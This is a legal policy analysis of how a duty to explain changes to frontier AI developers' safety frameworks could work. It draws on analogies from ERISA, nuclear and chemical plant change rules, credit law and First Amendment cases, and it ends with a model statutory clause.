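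The same court went further in *Collier v. Lincoln Life* (2022). An insurance agent with chronic pain sued after Lincoln refused her disability claim. The trial judge decided the claim afresh and ruled against her, finding that she was not credible and lacked objective medical evidence. Lincoln had relied on neither point when it refused the claim. The appeals court sent the case back, holding that a judge may not uphold a refusal on grounds the claimant had no chance to answer during the plan's own process.

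So a private company can operate under the *Chenery* rule. In benefit cases, the argument for the rule is fairness to the claimant, who can gather the right medical evidence only if she knows what the insurer doubts. The same argument would apply to anyone entitled to answer a developer's reasons.

The remedy is weaker. A successful claimant usually gets the unpaid benefits, perhaps with interest and legal fees, but no punitive damages. Courts often send a badly explained refusal back to the plan, which may refuse again for better reasons. The witness before the Senate Finance Committee wanted Congress to end that practice and allow damages in appropriate cases.

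### The Unum/Provident scandal

Provident, a large disability insurer, merged with its rival Unum in 1999. Langbein (2007) writes in *Trust Law as Regulatory Law* that the insurer ran a deliberate programme of refusing valid claims, and that the scandal exposed a major failing in how federal judges understood their job under ERISA.

An internal Provident memo of 2 October 1995 described the advantages of ERISA in litigation as "enormous". There were no juries or punitive damages, the company usually risked only the benefit in dispute, and judges might defer to its decision. The writer estimated that 12 claims outside ERISA, which Provident had settled for a total of $7.8 million, would have cost between nothing and $0.5 million if ERISA had applied. Refusing a valid claim therefore carried little financial risk. Many claimants would give up, and those who sued and overcame any judicial deference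 would recover at most what Provident already owed them.

Specific reasons were not enough to prevent this. An insurer can nearly always find a doctor who thinks a claimant could work, so a letter citing that doctor may look reasonable even if the company would have refused the claim whatever the doctor said. A judge who reviews one file at a time and defers to the insurer is unlikely to notice a policy behind thousands of refusals.

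Lawsuits outside ERISA did more to expose Provident's practices. Joan Hangarter, a chiropractor in California, had bought her own policy, so state law applied and she could challenge them before a jury. The jury awarded her about $7.7 million, including $5 million in punitive damages, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2004. That year the company agreed with regulators from most states to reopen more than 200,000 refused claims and pay a $15 million fine.

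Langbein blames the way courts borrowed from trust law. Someone who sets up a trust as a gift can tell judges to defer to the trustee, because donors can give their own money on whatever terms they like. But ERISA exists to protect workers from the people who run their plans, so Langbein thinks a plan's drafters should not be able to weaken that protection by giving themselves more discretion. *Discretionary Language, Conflicts of Interest, and Standard of Review* proposes that courts presume that refusals by conflicted insurers are void, decide the claims afresh and allow broad discovery into the conflict.

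The Supreme Court defended deference in *Conkright v. Frommert* (2010), reasoning that employers, who do not have to offer benefits at all, might offer less if lawsuits were unpredictable. This is a serious argument for voluntary benefits, but it is weaker where a company exposes strangers to a risk, because an AI developer could not lawfully respond by ceasing to write a framework. About half the states have since restricted discretion clauses in insurance policies, although these restrictions do not apply to employers that pay claims from their own funds.

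### Changing a nuclear plant

A refused claim concerns one person, but rules about changes to dangerous industrial plants cover decisions that raise the risk to everybody nearby. Those decisions are more like a framework change.

The operator of an American nuclear plant holds a licence that rests on a safety analysis report. The report describes the plant and contains the calculations showing that its safety systems will work. Under section 50.59 of the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator must get approval before making a change that would:

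1. increase the frequency of an accident more than minimally;
2. do the same for the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions;
3. do the same for the consequences of an accident;
4. do the same for the consequences of a malfunction;
5. make a new type of accident possible;
6. make a malfunction with a new result possible;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
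8. depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

If none of these applies, and the change does not affect the technical specifications in the licence, the operator can go ahead. But it must keep a written evaluation of why the change did not need approval and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and NRC inspectors, some of whom are based at the plant, can read them.

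This would fix one of the weakest parts of California's SB 53. Under that law, a developer that decides a change is not a "material modification" does not have to explain that decision to anyone, whereas a nuclear operator must write down its reasons when it decides it does not need permission. Criterion 8 would also catch a developer that kept the same danger threshold but switched to an easier test.

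Until 1999, an operator needed the NRC's approval for anything that raised an "unreviewed safety question" (NRC, 1999). The NRC rewrote the rule to clarify when approval was needed, after finding that its own staff and the industry had been reading it differently.

Clear criteria do not guarantee a good evaluation. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant after concluding, under section 50.59, that the new design as a whole did not need prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, inspectors found unexpected wear in many others, and the plant never reopened. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had missed a chance in a 2009 inspection to spot weaknesses in the company's evaluation. Because the evaluation existed, investigators could still see where it had gone wrong.

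Changes to emergency plans fall under a separate rule, section 50.54(q). The operator must get NRC approval before making a change that would reduce the plan's effectiveness, meaning the operator's ability to carry out an emergency function. The application must identify the change, give the reason for it, and explain why the revised plan would still meet the NRC's standards. For any other change, the operator must keep an analysis showing that effectiveness has not fallen and send the NRC a summary within 30 days after the change takes effect. SB 53 also allows 30 days, but for every material change, including those that weaken a safeguard.

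The NRC is now trying to loosen both rules. On 1 July 2026 it proposed *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which it called its most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades. The proposal would let operators use calculated probabilities of core damage and of a large early release of radiation to show that an increase in risk was minimal. They could also change some methods of evaluation without approval if the NRC had approved their programme for checking models. When changing an emergency plan, they would have to test for reduced effectiveness only if the change involved the most important functions, such as notification and protective action.

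The NRC argues that operators now avoid better computer models because adopting one can require a licence amendment. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when the NRC finalised a different rule. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) calls that rule the first major change to reactor regulations under a 2025 executive order.

### Chemical plants

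The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a simpler management-of-change rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), for plants that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. A company needs written procedures for any change to its chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures, unless it is replacing a part with an equivalent one. Before making a change, it must address the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. It must also inform and train the affected workers before restarting the process.

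The company approves its own changes and does not file its reasoning with OSHA, but inspectors can ask for it, and workers have a right to see the information the standard requires. The duty therefore depends heavily on the company following its own procedure. The 15 people who died at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 were in or near temporary office trailers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that contractors had moved into one of the trailers before BP finished the change review its policy required. Even for a wilful violation, OSHA's maximum fine was a little over $165,000 in 2025.

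The rule shows that a basic duty to give reasons would be a small burden. A developer could answer the same five questions about a dropped test in a few pages, and the document's date would show whether it did so before or after dropping the test.

### Lenders

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the complete application, and either give the specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let the lender say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. The official commentary requires the lender to give the factors it actually considered, without leaving out a principal one. An AI developer bound by that rule could not cite better technology and leave out a rival if the rival was also a principal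 reason for its decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes these rules, applied them to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it warned that a lender still had to give reasons even if its model was too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that picking the closest reason on a sample form was not enough if that reason was inaccurate or too vague. For example, a lender that reduced someone's credit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

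The Bureau can withdraw guidance like this quickly, as it did with 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars. Applicants can sue for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each. However, a lender may refuse them for a foolish reason as long as the stated reason is accurate and not discriminatory.

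### The four duties against the six parts

| Part | Benefit refusals | Nuclear plant changes | Chemical plant changes | Credit refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Refusing, cutting or ending a benefit | Changing the plant, its procedures or its emergency plan | Any change except a like-for-like replacement | Refusing credit or worsening its terms |
| Required considerations | Plan terms and the claimant's evidence | Eight criteria, or the emergency plan's effectiveness | Five listed subjects | None, beyond the ban on discrimination |
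| Record | Claim file, free to the claimant | Written evaluation, open to the NRC | Company documents, open to OSHA and workers | Application papers, usually for 25 months |
| Statement of reasons | Letter to the claimant | Summary or application to the NRC | Internal document | Notice to the applicant |
| Reviewer and standard of review | A court, often deferential | The NRC, before or after the change | OSHA, mostly checking procedure | Courts and regulators, checking accuracy and specificity |
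| Remedy | Benefits, or a new decision | Refusal of approval, orders and fines | Fines and orders to fix the problem | Damages and penalties, but usually not the loan |

### What a developer lacks

ERISA's requirement to give reasons works because each refusal has an identified claimant. Glenn knew that MetLife had stopped paying her, had money at stake and could sue for it. When an AI developer raises its bioweapons threshold, there is no such claimant to notify.

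ERISA judges also have a plan document to apply, and they review the reasons given for decisions made under it. An employer owes far less explanation when it changes the plan. In *McGann v. H & H Music Co.* (1991), a company cut the maximum lifetime benefit for AIDS-related claims from $1 million to $5,000 after an employee told it he had AIDS. An appeals court allowed the cut because the company had never promised to keep the old terms and had changed them for everyone. Other laws might prevent such a cut today, but ERISA still generally lets employers amend health and disability plans without justifying the decision. A developer's change to its framework is more like that amendment than like MetLife's refusal. ERISA is therefore less useful as a model for reviewing such changes than for reviewing whether a developer followed its framework, for example when it decides that a new model has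 not reached a threshold.

The nuclear rules do cover changes, but they depend on three conditions that no frontier developer faces. An operator needs a licence to run its plant, and the NRC can withhold it. Inspectors visit regularly and do not have to wait for a whistleblower. The NRC also approved the original safety case, which is the baseline for judging whether a change causes "more than a minimal increase". A frontier developer's baseline is whatever it last wrote. If a rule examined only changes, a company with a weak framework would have less to explain than one that had promised a lot and then retreated.

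Even an approved baseline can shift under section 50.59, because changes the operator has already evaluated become part of the report against which it measures the next change. A series of minimal increases in risk could therefore add up. Nuclear engineers can estimate the total from decades of operating data, but AI developers have no accepted figure for the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. They would often have to argue without numbers about whether a change had increased that chance.

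## Free-speech limits on compelled explanations in the United States

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution may give a company the right to stay silent, because courts treat a law that compels speech much like one that restricts it, and they protect corporations as well as individuals. A developer could therefore ask a court to block a duty to explain framework changes before it had explained any. NHTSA could not have claimed this right to defend its silence about airbags, because the First Amendment protects speakers from the government, and a federal agency is part of the government.

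### Opinions and facts

A law that dictates what someone says usually faces strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, so the law fails if a less restrictive one would serve that interest.

Businesses get less protection against being required to state facts about what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device, promising that they would owe no legal fees if they lost but not mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission because he had little constitutional interest in withholding facts about his own services. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information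 about its products or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws they review under this standard.

An intermediate test applies to commercial speech that doesn't qualify for *Zauderer*. It requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes growing disagreement about when each test applies. Some judges would confine *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements, and Justice Thomas has written that the Supreme Court "should reconsider" it, according to AEI.

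Courts have also become quicker to find a disclosure controversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in anti-abortion pregnancy centres. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let Berkeley require warnings about radiation from mobile phones. But it later blocked a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, as they also do about catastrophic risk from AI.

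### Three decisions from 2024

The case that most threatens a duty to give reasons is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which concerned a California law, AB 587. The law required large social media platforms to report to the state Attorney General twice a year on whether their terms of service defined hate speech, disinformation and several other categories, how they moderated such content, and how many posts they had acted against. Judge Smith (2024) held for the Ninth Circuit that these requirements probably failed strict scrutiny, which California did not argue they could pass. He accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but considered its "opinions about and reasons for those policies" to be different in kind.

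Read literally, that phrase covers the justification that SB 53 requires. But AB 587 did not require platforms to give reasons for their policies, so a later court could treat the remark as unnecessary to the decision. Smith was also worried about "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", such as whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation.

A month earlier, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit had considered a California law requiring businesses to write a risk assessment for any new online service that children were likely to use before offering it. They had to consider, among other things, whether the service's design could expose children to harmful content, and then plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that this requirement, too, probably failed strict scrutiny, because it made companies give opinions on which content was harmful and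 then act as censors for the state.

The judges left room for other kinds of risk report, writing that requiring businesses to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" from their services "might not create a problem". This law troubled them because the risk it covered was children seeing speech the state disliked. A developer assessing whether its model could help someone make a pathogen is also assessing what the model might write, but the harm comes from the pathogen.

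In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed Florida and Texas laws that, among other things, required platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts. One appeals court had blocked Florida's requirement as too burdensome, since a platform might have to explain millions of decisions and risk damages of up to $100,000 a claim. Another had upheld the Texas version. The Supreme Court vacated both rulings because neither court had considered everything the laws covered. Citing *Zauderer*, it told them to ask whether the required disclosures "unduly burden expression", but it did not decide that question itself. The objection to Florida's requirement would be weak if applied to safety frameworks, which developers revise a few times a year at most.

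### What changed, why, and whether the risk is acceptable

Take again the company that lets its models raise novices' success at bioweapons-related tasks by 20 percentage points instead of 10. A law could require it to publish any of three statements:

1. **What changed:** "We raised the limit from 10 points to 20."
2. **Why:** "The old limit produced false alarms, and rivals had released models that would fail it."
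3. **An opinion on the remaining risk:** "We consider the risk from models below the new limit acceptable."

No court has ruled on a duty to publish any of these about a safety framework, so estimates of how each would fare must rely on cases about other industries.

A duty to list changes looks safest. Whether the limit rose to 20 is a question of fact, and the developer can describe the change in its own words. The court that blocked Florida's requirement to explain each removal thought the state's requirement to disclose rule changes was probably valid. AB 587 also made platforms describe any changes to their terms of service, but Smith expressly did not rule on that requirement.

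Zhu wants developers to state the direction of each change, but requiring this is slightly riskier. A developer might sincerely believe that a higher limit combined with a better test is stricter overall, and would object to a law that made it write "weakened". Requiring a redline of the old text instead would avoid this dispute.

The company could also argue that a framework isn't commercial speech. That argument would be difficult to make about a model on sale, since developers advertise their safeguards to customers. It would be easier to make about a model the company uses only internally, because no customer is deciding whether to buy it.

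A duty to give reasons is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, and how vulnerable probably depends on the question. The answer to "Which considerations led you to make this change?" may be embarrassing, but it is a fact about what happened inside the company, like a lender's principal reason for refusing a loan. Answering "Why is this change right?" requires an argument, and any honest answer would involve opinions about AI risk, foreign competition and perhaps regulation. The word "justification" in SB 53 could mean either kind of answer, and a court that wanted to uphold the law might choose the narrower, factual meaning.

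The best precedent for requiring reasons comes from securities law. In 2023 the SEC told listed companies to explain why they had bought back their own shares. A federal appeals court in New Orleans applied *Zauderer* and rejected the First Amendment challenge, even though the rule required companies to disclose their motives. The SEC still lost, because it had not met its own duty to respond adequately to comments and properly analyse the rule's costs and benefits.

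A required opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable would be the most vulnerable of the three to a First Amendment challenge. "Acceptable" is a value judgment, and legislators, scientists and rival developers disagree about it. A developer that thinks the state exaggerates catastrophic risk could object that the law forces it to discuss its product in the state's terms. California would answer that the developer is free to write that the risk is negligible. Smith gave a similar argument little weight in *X Corp.*, where platforms were free to report that they had no policy on hate speech. A requirement to report the test results and the estimated failure rate of each filter would be much easier to defend.

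California might still win under strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, and a list of changes would not reveal whether a developer had loosened a safeguard because of new evidence or because of a rival. But the state would have to show that no narrower duty would serve that interest, and the most obvious alternative is a duty to disclose only facts.

### The suit over training data

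California's AB 2013 is the first AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court on constitutional grounds, according to Swift (2026). It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models, but he applied the intermediate test instead of *Zauderer*, which he considered too far removed from this kind of disclosure. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies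 to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The trial court has paused its proceedings, but developers must still publish the summaries.

Most of the disclosures AB 2013 requires are plainly factual, such as the sources of the data and whether it includes personal information. But developers must also explain how the data serves the system's purpose and why they cleaned or processed it. xAI singled out these questions about purpose. Harrow and Rashkovich (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, reply on behalf of a safety group and 28 scholars and organisations that nobody finds developers' reasons for cleaning data controversial. If the Ninth Circuit discusses this point, it could issue the first appellate ruling on requiring an AI developer to give reasons, although the reasons at issue are very minor.

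Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling could affect the laws in California, New York and Illinois that require safety frameworks. If the judges applied strict scrutiny to required disclosures of facts about training data, even a duty to list framework changes would be at risk. If they applied *Zauderer*, that duty would probably survive, but a duty to justify the changes would remain uncertain. Rashkovich expects California to win. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports the state on the free-speech claim, although the institute exists to defend free speech.

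xAI has also sued over Colorado's AI Act, which is aimed mainly at discrimination. HR Dive quotes its complaint about a state-imposed "orthodoxy on controversial topics of great public concern".

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have brought a First Amendment challenge to SB 53. xAI published its own framework on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. The lack of a suit may show only that SB 53 has been easy to comply with so far. A developer facing a penalty for a thin justification would have more reason to raise the First Amendment and could do so as a defence.

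### Reports about dangerous products

Governments have long required companies to report on dangerous products, and defenders of AI transparency laws regard these laws as another such requirement. Drug makers must disclose harmful interactions, and cigarette packets carry health warnings. Harrow and Rashkovich point out that legislators need to require disclosure because companies would often prefer to say nothing.

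The closest recent case supports compelled explanations. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report price information to a state agency, including what contributed to large increases, and the agency publishes most of it. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit classified these reports as commercial speech and rejected the industry's First Amendment challenge. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reads the decision as reserving strict scrutiny for reports to government that require a political or ideological statement. On that reading, courts would probably apply a more lenient standard to a requirement that a developer explain why it changed a biological test, but might apply strict scrutiny to a requirement that it give its views on whether the industry should slow down.

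The U.S. Supreme Court may overturn the decision. The manufacturers have asked it to do so, and in June 2026 the justices invited the federal government's views. They do this for only about a dozen petitions a term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*).

Drug prices also differ from catastrophic risk because they matter to the buyer. Courts have justified lenient review largely by the customer's interest in accurate information, whereas a pandemic would mostly kill people who had never used the model. Lenient review may still apply to a disclosure law that mainly serves another purpose. In 2001 an appeals court applied *Zauderer* to a Vermont law requiring labels on light bulbs that contained mercury, although the law's main purpose was to keep mercury out of the environment.

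The argument that compelled reports are ordinary regulation is stronger when a report supports a rule about conduct. A nuclear operator's written safety evaluations are incidental to the NRC's control over changes to the plant. California made a similar argument in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, but the Ninth Circuit rejected it because the main effect of the assessment requirement was to compel speech. A court could reject the argument for SB 53 for the same reason, since the law mostly requires developers to write things down, though California could argue that the justifications help it penalise developers that break their frameworks. A licensing law would restrict developers far more but might be easier to defend against a free-speech claim.

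Confidential filing would ease the First Amendment problem somewhat, because a developer that explains itself only to a regulator does not have to broadcast a message it dislikes. xAI itself tries to distinguish *Stolfi* as a case about reports to government. But the First Amendment still applies to confidential filings. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities confidentially report their major donors to the Attorney General.

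The judges in *NetChoice v. Bonta* thought that confidentiality might count in the state's favour by reducing the burden on companies, but they saw that it also undercut the aim of informing the public, who would never read the assessments. A state could avoid that contradiction by requiring reasons for a different purpose, such as helping a regulator decide which models to investigate. It could still make developers publish the list of changes, so the public would know when a developer had dropped a safeguard, though only the regulator would see the reasons.

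## What an enforceable duty for frontier developers would contain

A legislature that wanted frontier developers to defend changes to their frameworks would have to decide how to handle each of the six parts of the agency duty. Several choices are fairly easy because existing laws have shown what goes wrong. The remedy is the hardest choice because an effective one might lead companies to promise less.

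### The changes that count

California's SB 53 leaves the developer to decide whether it has made a "material modification" to its framework. Zhu tested each commitment separately, but SB 53 refers to the framework as a whole, so a developer could argue that dropping one commitment out of seventy is not material. No state agency or official can settle this by regulation. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the Attorney General update some of the law's definitions, but the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend updates to the legislature.

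A law could instead cover every edit, as the EU's code does, or list the kinds of change that count. Covering every edit prevents arguments about which changes are material, but makes the important ones hard to find among minor corrections. A list is better, and it could consist of the six tests Zhu used to decide whether a change was material.

The list would also have to cover changes that could let a developer avoid the duty. A developer can move a commitment to another document. Zhu found eight such moves in the revisions that developers explained, and developers had not clearly announced six of them. A developer can also replace a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine cases of this, two with material changes. Or it can keep the wording of a threshold but switch to an easier test, which the nuclear rules already treat as a change.

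If a developer explains a change to its safety commitments 30 days afterwards, as SB 53 allows, reviewers can only criticise what it has already done. The law should therefore require advance notice, but only when a developer loosens a commitment, so that a company that discovers a danger can still tighten a safeguard overnight. Making a developer write "weakened" would raise a free-speech problem. The law could avoid this by requiring notice whenever the new text permits anything that the old text did not, which anyone can check by comparing the two.

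### What the developer must address and keep

The shortest useful list of required considerations has three items: how the change affects catastrophic risk, what alternatives the developer considered, and why it acted, including any influence from competition and revenue. The first two come from *State Farm*. The third differs from agency law because a company may lawfully respond to a rival and would only have to disclose that it did. A longer list would give critics more grounds for a challenge and lead lawyers to write more boilerplate. Reliance could be a fourth item, since it can require an agency to explain more under *Fox*. But employees and customers who relied on a promise can influence the company in ways that people at risk from a pandemic cannot, so a law aimed at catastrophic risk could leave reliance out.

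The record should contain everything the decision-makers had in front of them, including objections from safety staff. A company could file it with a regulator, which would fix its contents and date but create a store of secrets worth stealing. Keeping the record at the company is safer but makes tampering easier. A compromise that takes little effort is for the company to keep the files and send the regulator a hash of each one, a short code that will no longer match the file if anyone edits it. Zhu used hashes to fix the framework versions in the study.

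SB 53's five-year retention period is too short for harms that take longer to appear. The nuclear rule lasts as long as the plant's licence. The nearest equivalent would require a developer to keep the record for as long as it offers any model released under the changed commitment, and for some years afterwards. Long retention would make the records less candid, because people hold back when they expect strangers to read their objections a decade later.

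### Who reads the reasons

British companies wrote boilerplate for decades while nobody regularly sent it back. A reviewer therefore has to read every justification rather than wait for a whistleblower or news story to raise suspicion. The workload would be small, since Zhu counted 19 revisions with new version labels over about three years among the developers that had published frameworks. An office with a few technical staff could examine each one properly, and could hire private verifiers like those proposed in SB 813.

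The office would need the whole record and a standard of review. Hard look review suits cases where a developer loosens a commitment, because the office can defer to the developer's reading of its own test results but still require the developer to discuss the obvious alternatives. When a developer tightens a commitment, the office needs to do little more than check that the new version is stricter.

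People at risk could send objections to the office, which would have to answer the significant ones in writing. A court could then review the office's decision as it would any other agency's. Federal courts would turn away most members of the public because they could not show a personal injury, but California courts sometimes let people without one seek an order enforcing an important public duty.

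### When the reasons fail

If a developer fails to give adequate reasons, the law could punish it, require it to explain itself again, or hold it to its earlier commitment. The differences are easiest to see with a model that brings in $20 million a day.

If the only penalty is a fine, a developer can give bad reasons and pay it. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals 72 minutes of that model's revenue. A legislature could raise the maximum, but a judge might hesitate to impose a very large fine for an inadequate explanation, and the loosened commitment would still take effect.

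An order to explain again resembles the remand without vacatur that courts sometimes give agencies. It imposes little burden and preserves the company's right to decide. But the looser commitment stays in effect while the company rewrites the memo, and the company may release a model in the meantime. If it has let people download the model, it cannot recall those copies.

The third remedy keeps the old commitment in force until the developer gives adequate reasons. This is the nearest equivalent to vacatur, because a court that vacates an agency's new rule normally revives the rule it replaced. The developer can't gain from a change it has failed to justify, so it has a strong incentive to write good reasons the first time. If the old commitment blocked the release, a 30-day delay would hold up $600 million of revenue, some of which the company might recover later.

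This remedy is also the most intrusive of the three. A private company that is fined or ordered to explain itself can still act as it chooses, but this remedy makes it keep a commitment that perhaps no law required it to make. A slow or mistaken reviewer could hold up a harmless product. The old commitment might also have become impossible to keep, or even dangerous if it required a test that leaked hazardous information.

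Courts face the same difficulty with agencies. Since *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington has weighed the seriousness of the flaw in an agency's reasoning against the disruption that striking down its action would cause. A reviewer of framework changes could do the same. The law would also have to settle what happens if the reviewer misses its deadline. If the change takes effect, an understaffed office will let changes through unreviewed. But if the change stays blocked, the office can veto it by doing nothing, which would turn the duty to explain into a licensing system that the legislature never enacted.

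### A model clause

A clause that made these choices might read as follows, with "the Office" standing for the reviewer:

1. This section applies to every commitment about assessing or limiting catastrophic risk that a large frontier developer has published in any document, and to the tests it uses to apply that commitment.
2. A developer *loosens* a commitment if the change permits it to do, or leave undone, anything that the earlier commitment did not permit.
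3. The developer shall publish a list of every commitment it changes, adds or removes, with the old and new wording, and shall mark each one it loosens. It shall do so at least 30 days before a loosening takes effect, and otherwise on the day of the change.
4. For each loosening, the developer shall publish the considerations that led to it, including any about competitors or revenue; its evidence of the effect on catastrophic risk; and the main alternatives, including keeping the commitment, with its grounds for rejecting them.
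5. The developer shall keep everything that the people who made the decision had before them, including objections from safety staff, until ten years after it withdraws the last model released under the new wording. The Office may inspect all of it.
6. The developer may withhold from the public, but not from the Office, details that would reveal a trade secret or help someone cause harm. The Office may order it to publish anything it has withheld on other grounds.
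7. Within 30 days of publication, the Office shall decide in writing whether the developer addressed the matters in paragraph 4 and whether its reasons fit its evidence. It shall consider only the reasons the developer gave at the time. If they are inadequate, the earlier commitment stays in force until the developer gives adequate ones, unless the Office finds that this would do more harm than good. If the Office does not decide in time, the change takes effect.

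The last sentence of paragraph 7 favours the developer. An office that missed the deadline would have little excuse, because it would have so few revisions to read.

### Anthropic's version 3.0 under the clause

The clause would have required Anthropic to publish its list and reasons by 25 January 2026, 30 days before version 3.0 replaced the old policy. Paragraph 1 would have covered the policy even though Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document.

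The list would have been long, because in Zhu's coding the revision weakened, removed or moved 56 existing commitments, strengthened four and added 26. The public would have learned of 27 changes whose topics Anthropic never mentioned in its account, such as the end of its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic would have had to give reasons for most of the 56, though one reason could have covered many of them. It would only have had to list the commitments that it moved to its compliance document without weakening them.

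The four reasons Anthropic published for its decision on the pause commitment already supplied most of what paragraph 4 requires, but it would have had to add three things. The first is its evidence for predicting that a lone pause could make the world less safe, though the clause does not demand a numerical estimate that nobody could support. The second is whether revenue or a rival's plans influenced the decision. If neither did, Anthropic could have said so, knowing that the Office could check. The third is why it did not instead keep the promise and rely on the footnote that already allowed for careless competitors.

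The Office would have seen the full results of the inconclusive laboratory trial, any objections from staff, and the papers sent to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic could have withheld from the public its training methods, the weak points in its security, and the details of the trial that would help someone make a weapon, but it could not have withheld a disagreement among its experts.

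The Office would probably have rejected the first version for ignoring the footnote. Anthropic could then have given the answer that Williams and Freund later gave for it, about the temptation the footnote created, which might have taken a week. Keeping the pause commitment in force meanwhile would have done little harm, because Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

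So the clause would probably not have preserved the pause commitment. It might have preserved some smaller commitments, because a company that must explain in writing why it is dropping a list of dangerous capabilities may find that it has no reason to drop it.

### The proposals now on the table

Zhu's proposal to make developers list each material change and its direction is narrower than the clause. It includes a trigger and part of a statement of reasons, but no reviewer or remedy. Zhu notes that the EU AI Office already receives every framework update from the companies that signed its code, so it could start counting silent changes without a new law.

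The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide to implementing SB 53, which Ziosi helped write, works within the existing statute. It treats the law as a way for public bodies to verify companies' claims and gather evidence for later policy. It leaves California to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks must be. That choice affects every other part of the duty, because a commitment that is too vague can't be enforced. The guide also accepts that policy should develop beyond SB 53.

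California's own recommendations, released the same month, go well beyond verification. The governor proposed that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, that developers undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature would have to act on these proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

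*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, also calls for legislation. It lists five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Embedded evaluators would add the most to the record of a company's decisions. In an earlier essay, Amodei proposed giving them employee-like access, which would let them see decisions being made, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. The new outline was well timed because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) noted the day the outline appeared.

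Three federal proposals were drawing attention in early December. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service reports was due to be introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

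Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also mandate safety frameworks and impose civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

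| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Parts it would mainly supply |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu's enumeration duty | Academic proposal | Trigger; a list of changes, without reasons |
| Carnegie Endowment guide | Advice on an existing law | Reviewer, through public checks on companies' claims |
| California's recommendations | Need legislation | Required considerations, through state standards; reviewer; emergency remedy |
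| Amodei's outline | Principles, not a bill | Required considerations; access to the record; reviewer; power to block risky training |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill, not law | Reviewer; power to block models |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, not law | Trigger, at a model's release; reviewer; refusal of approval |
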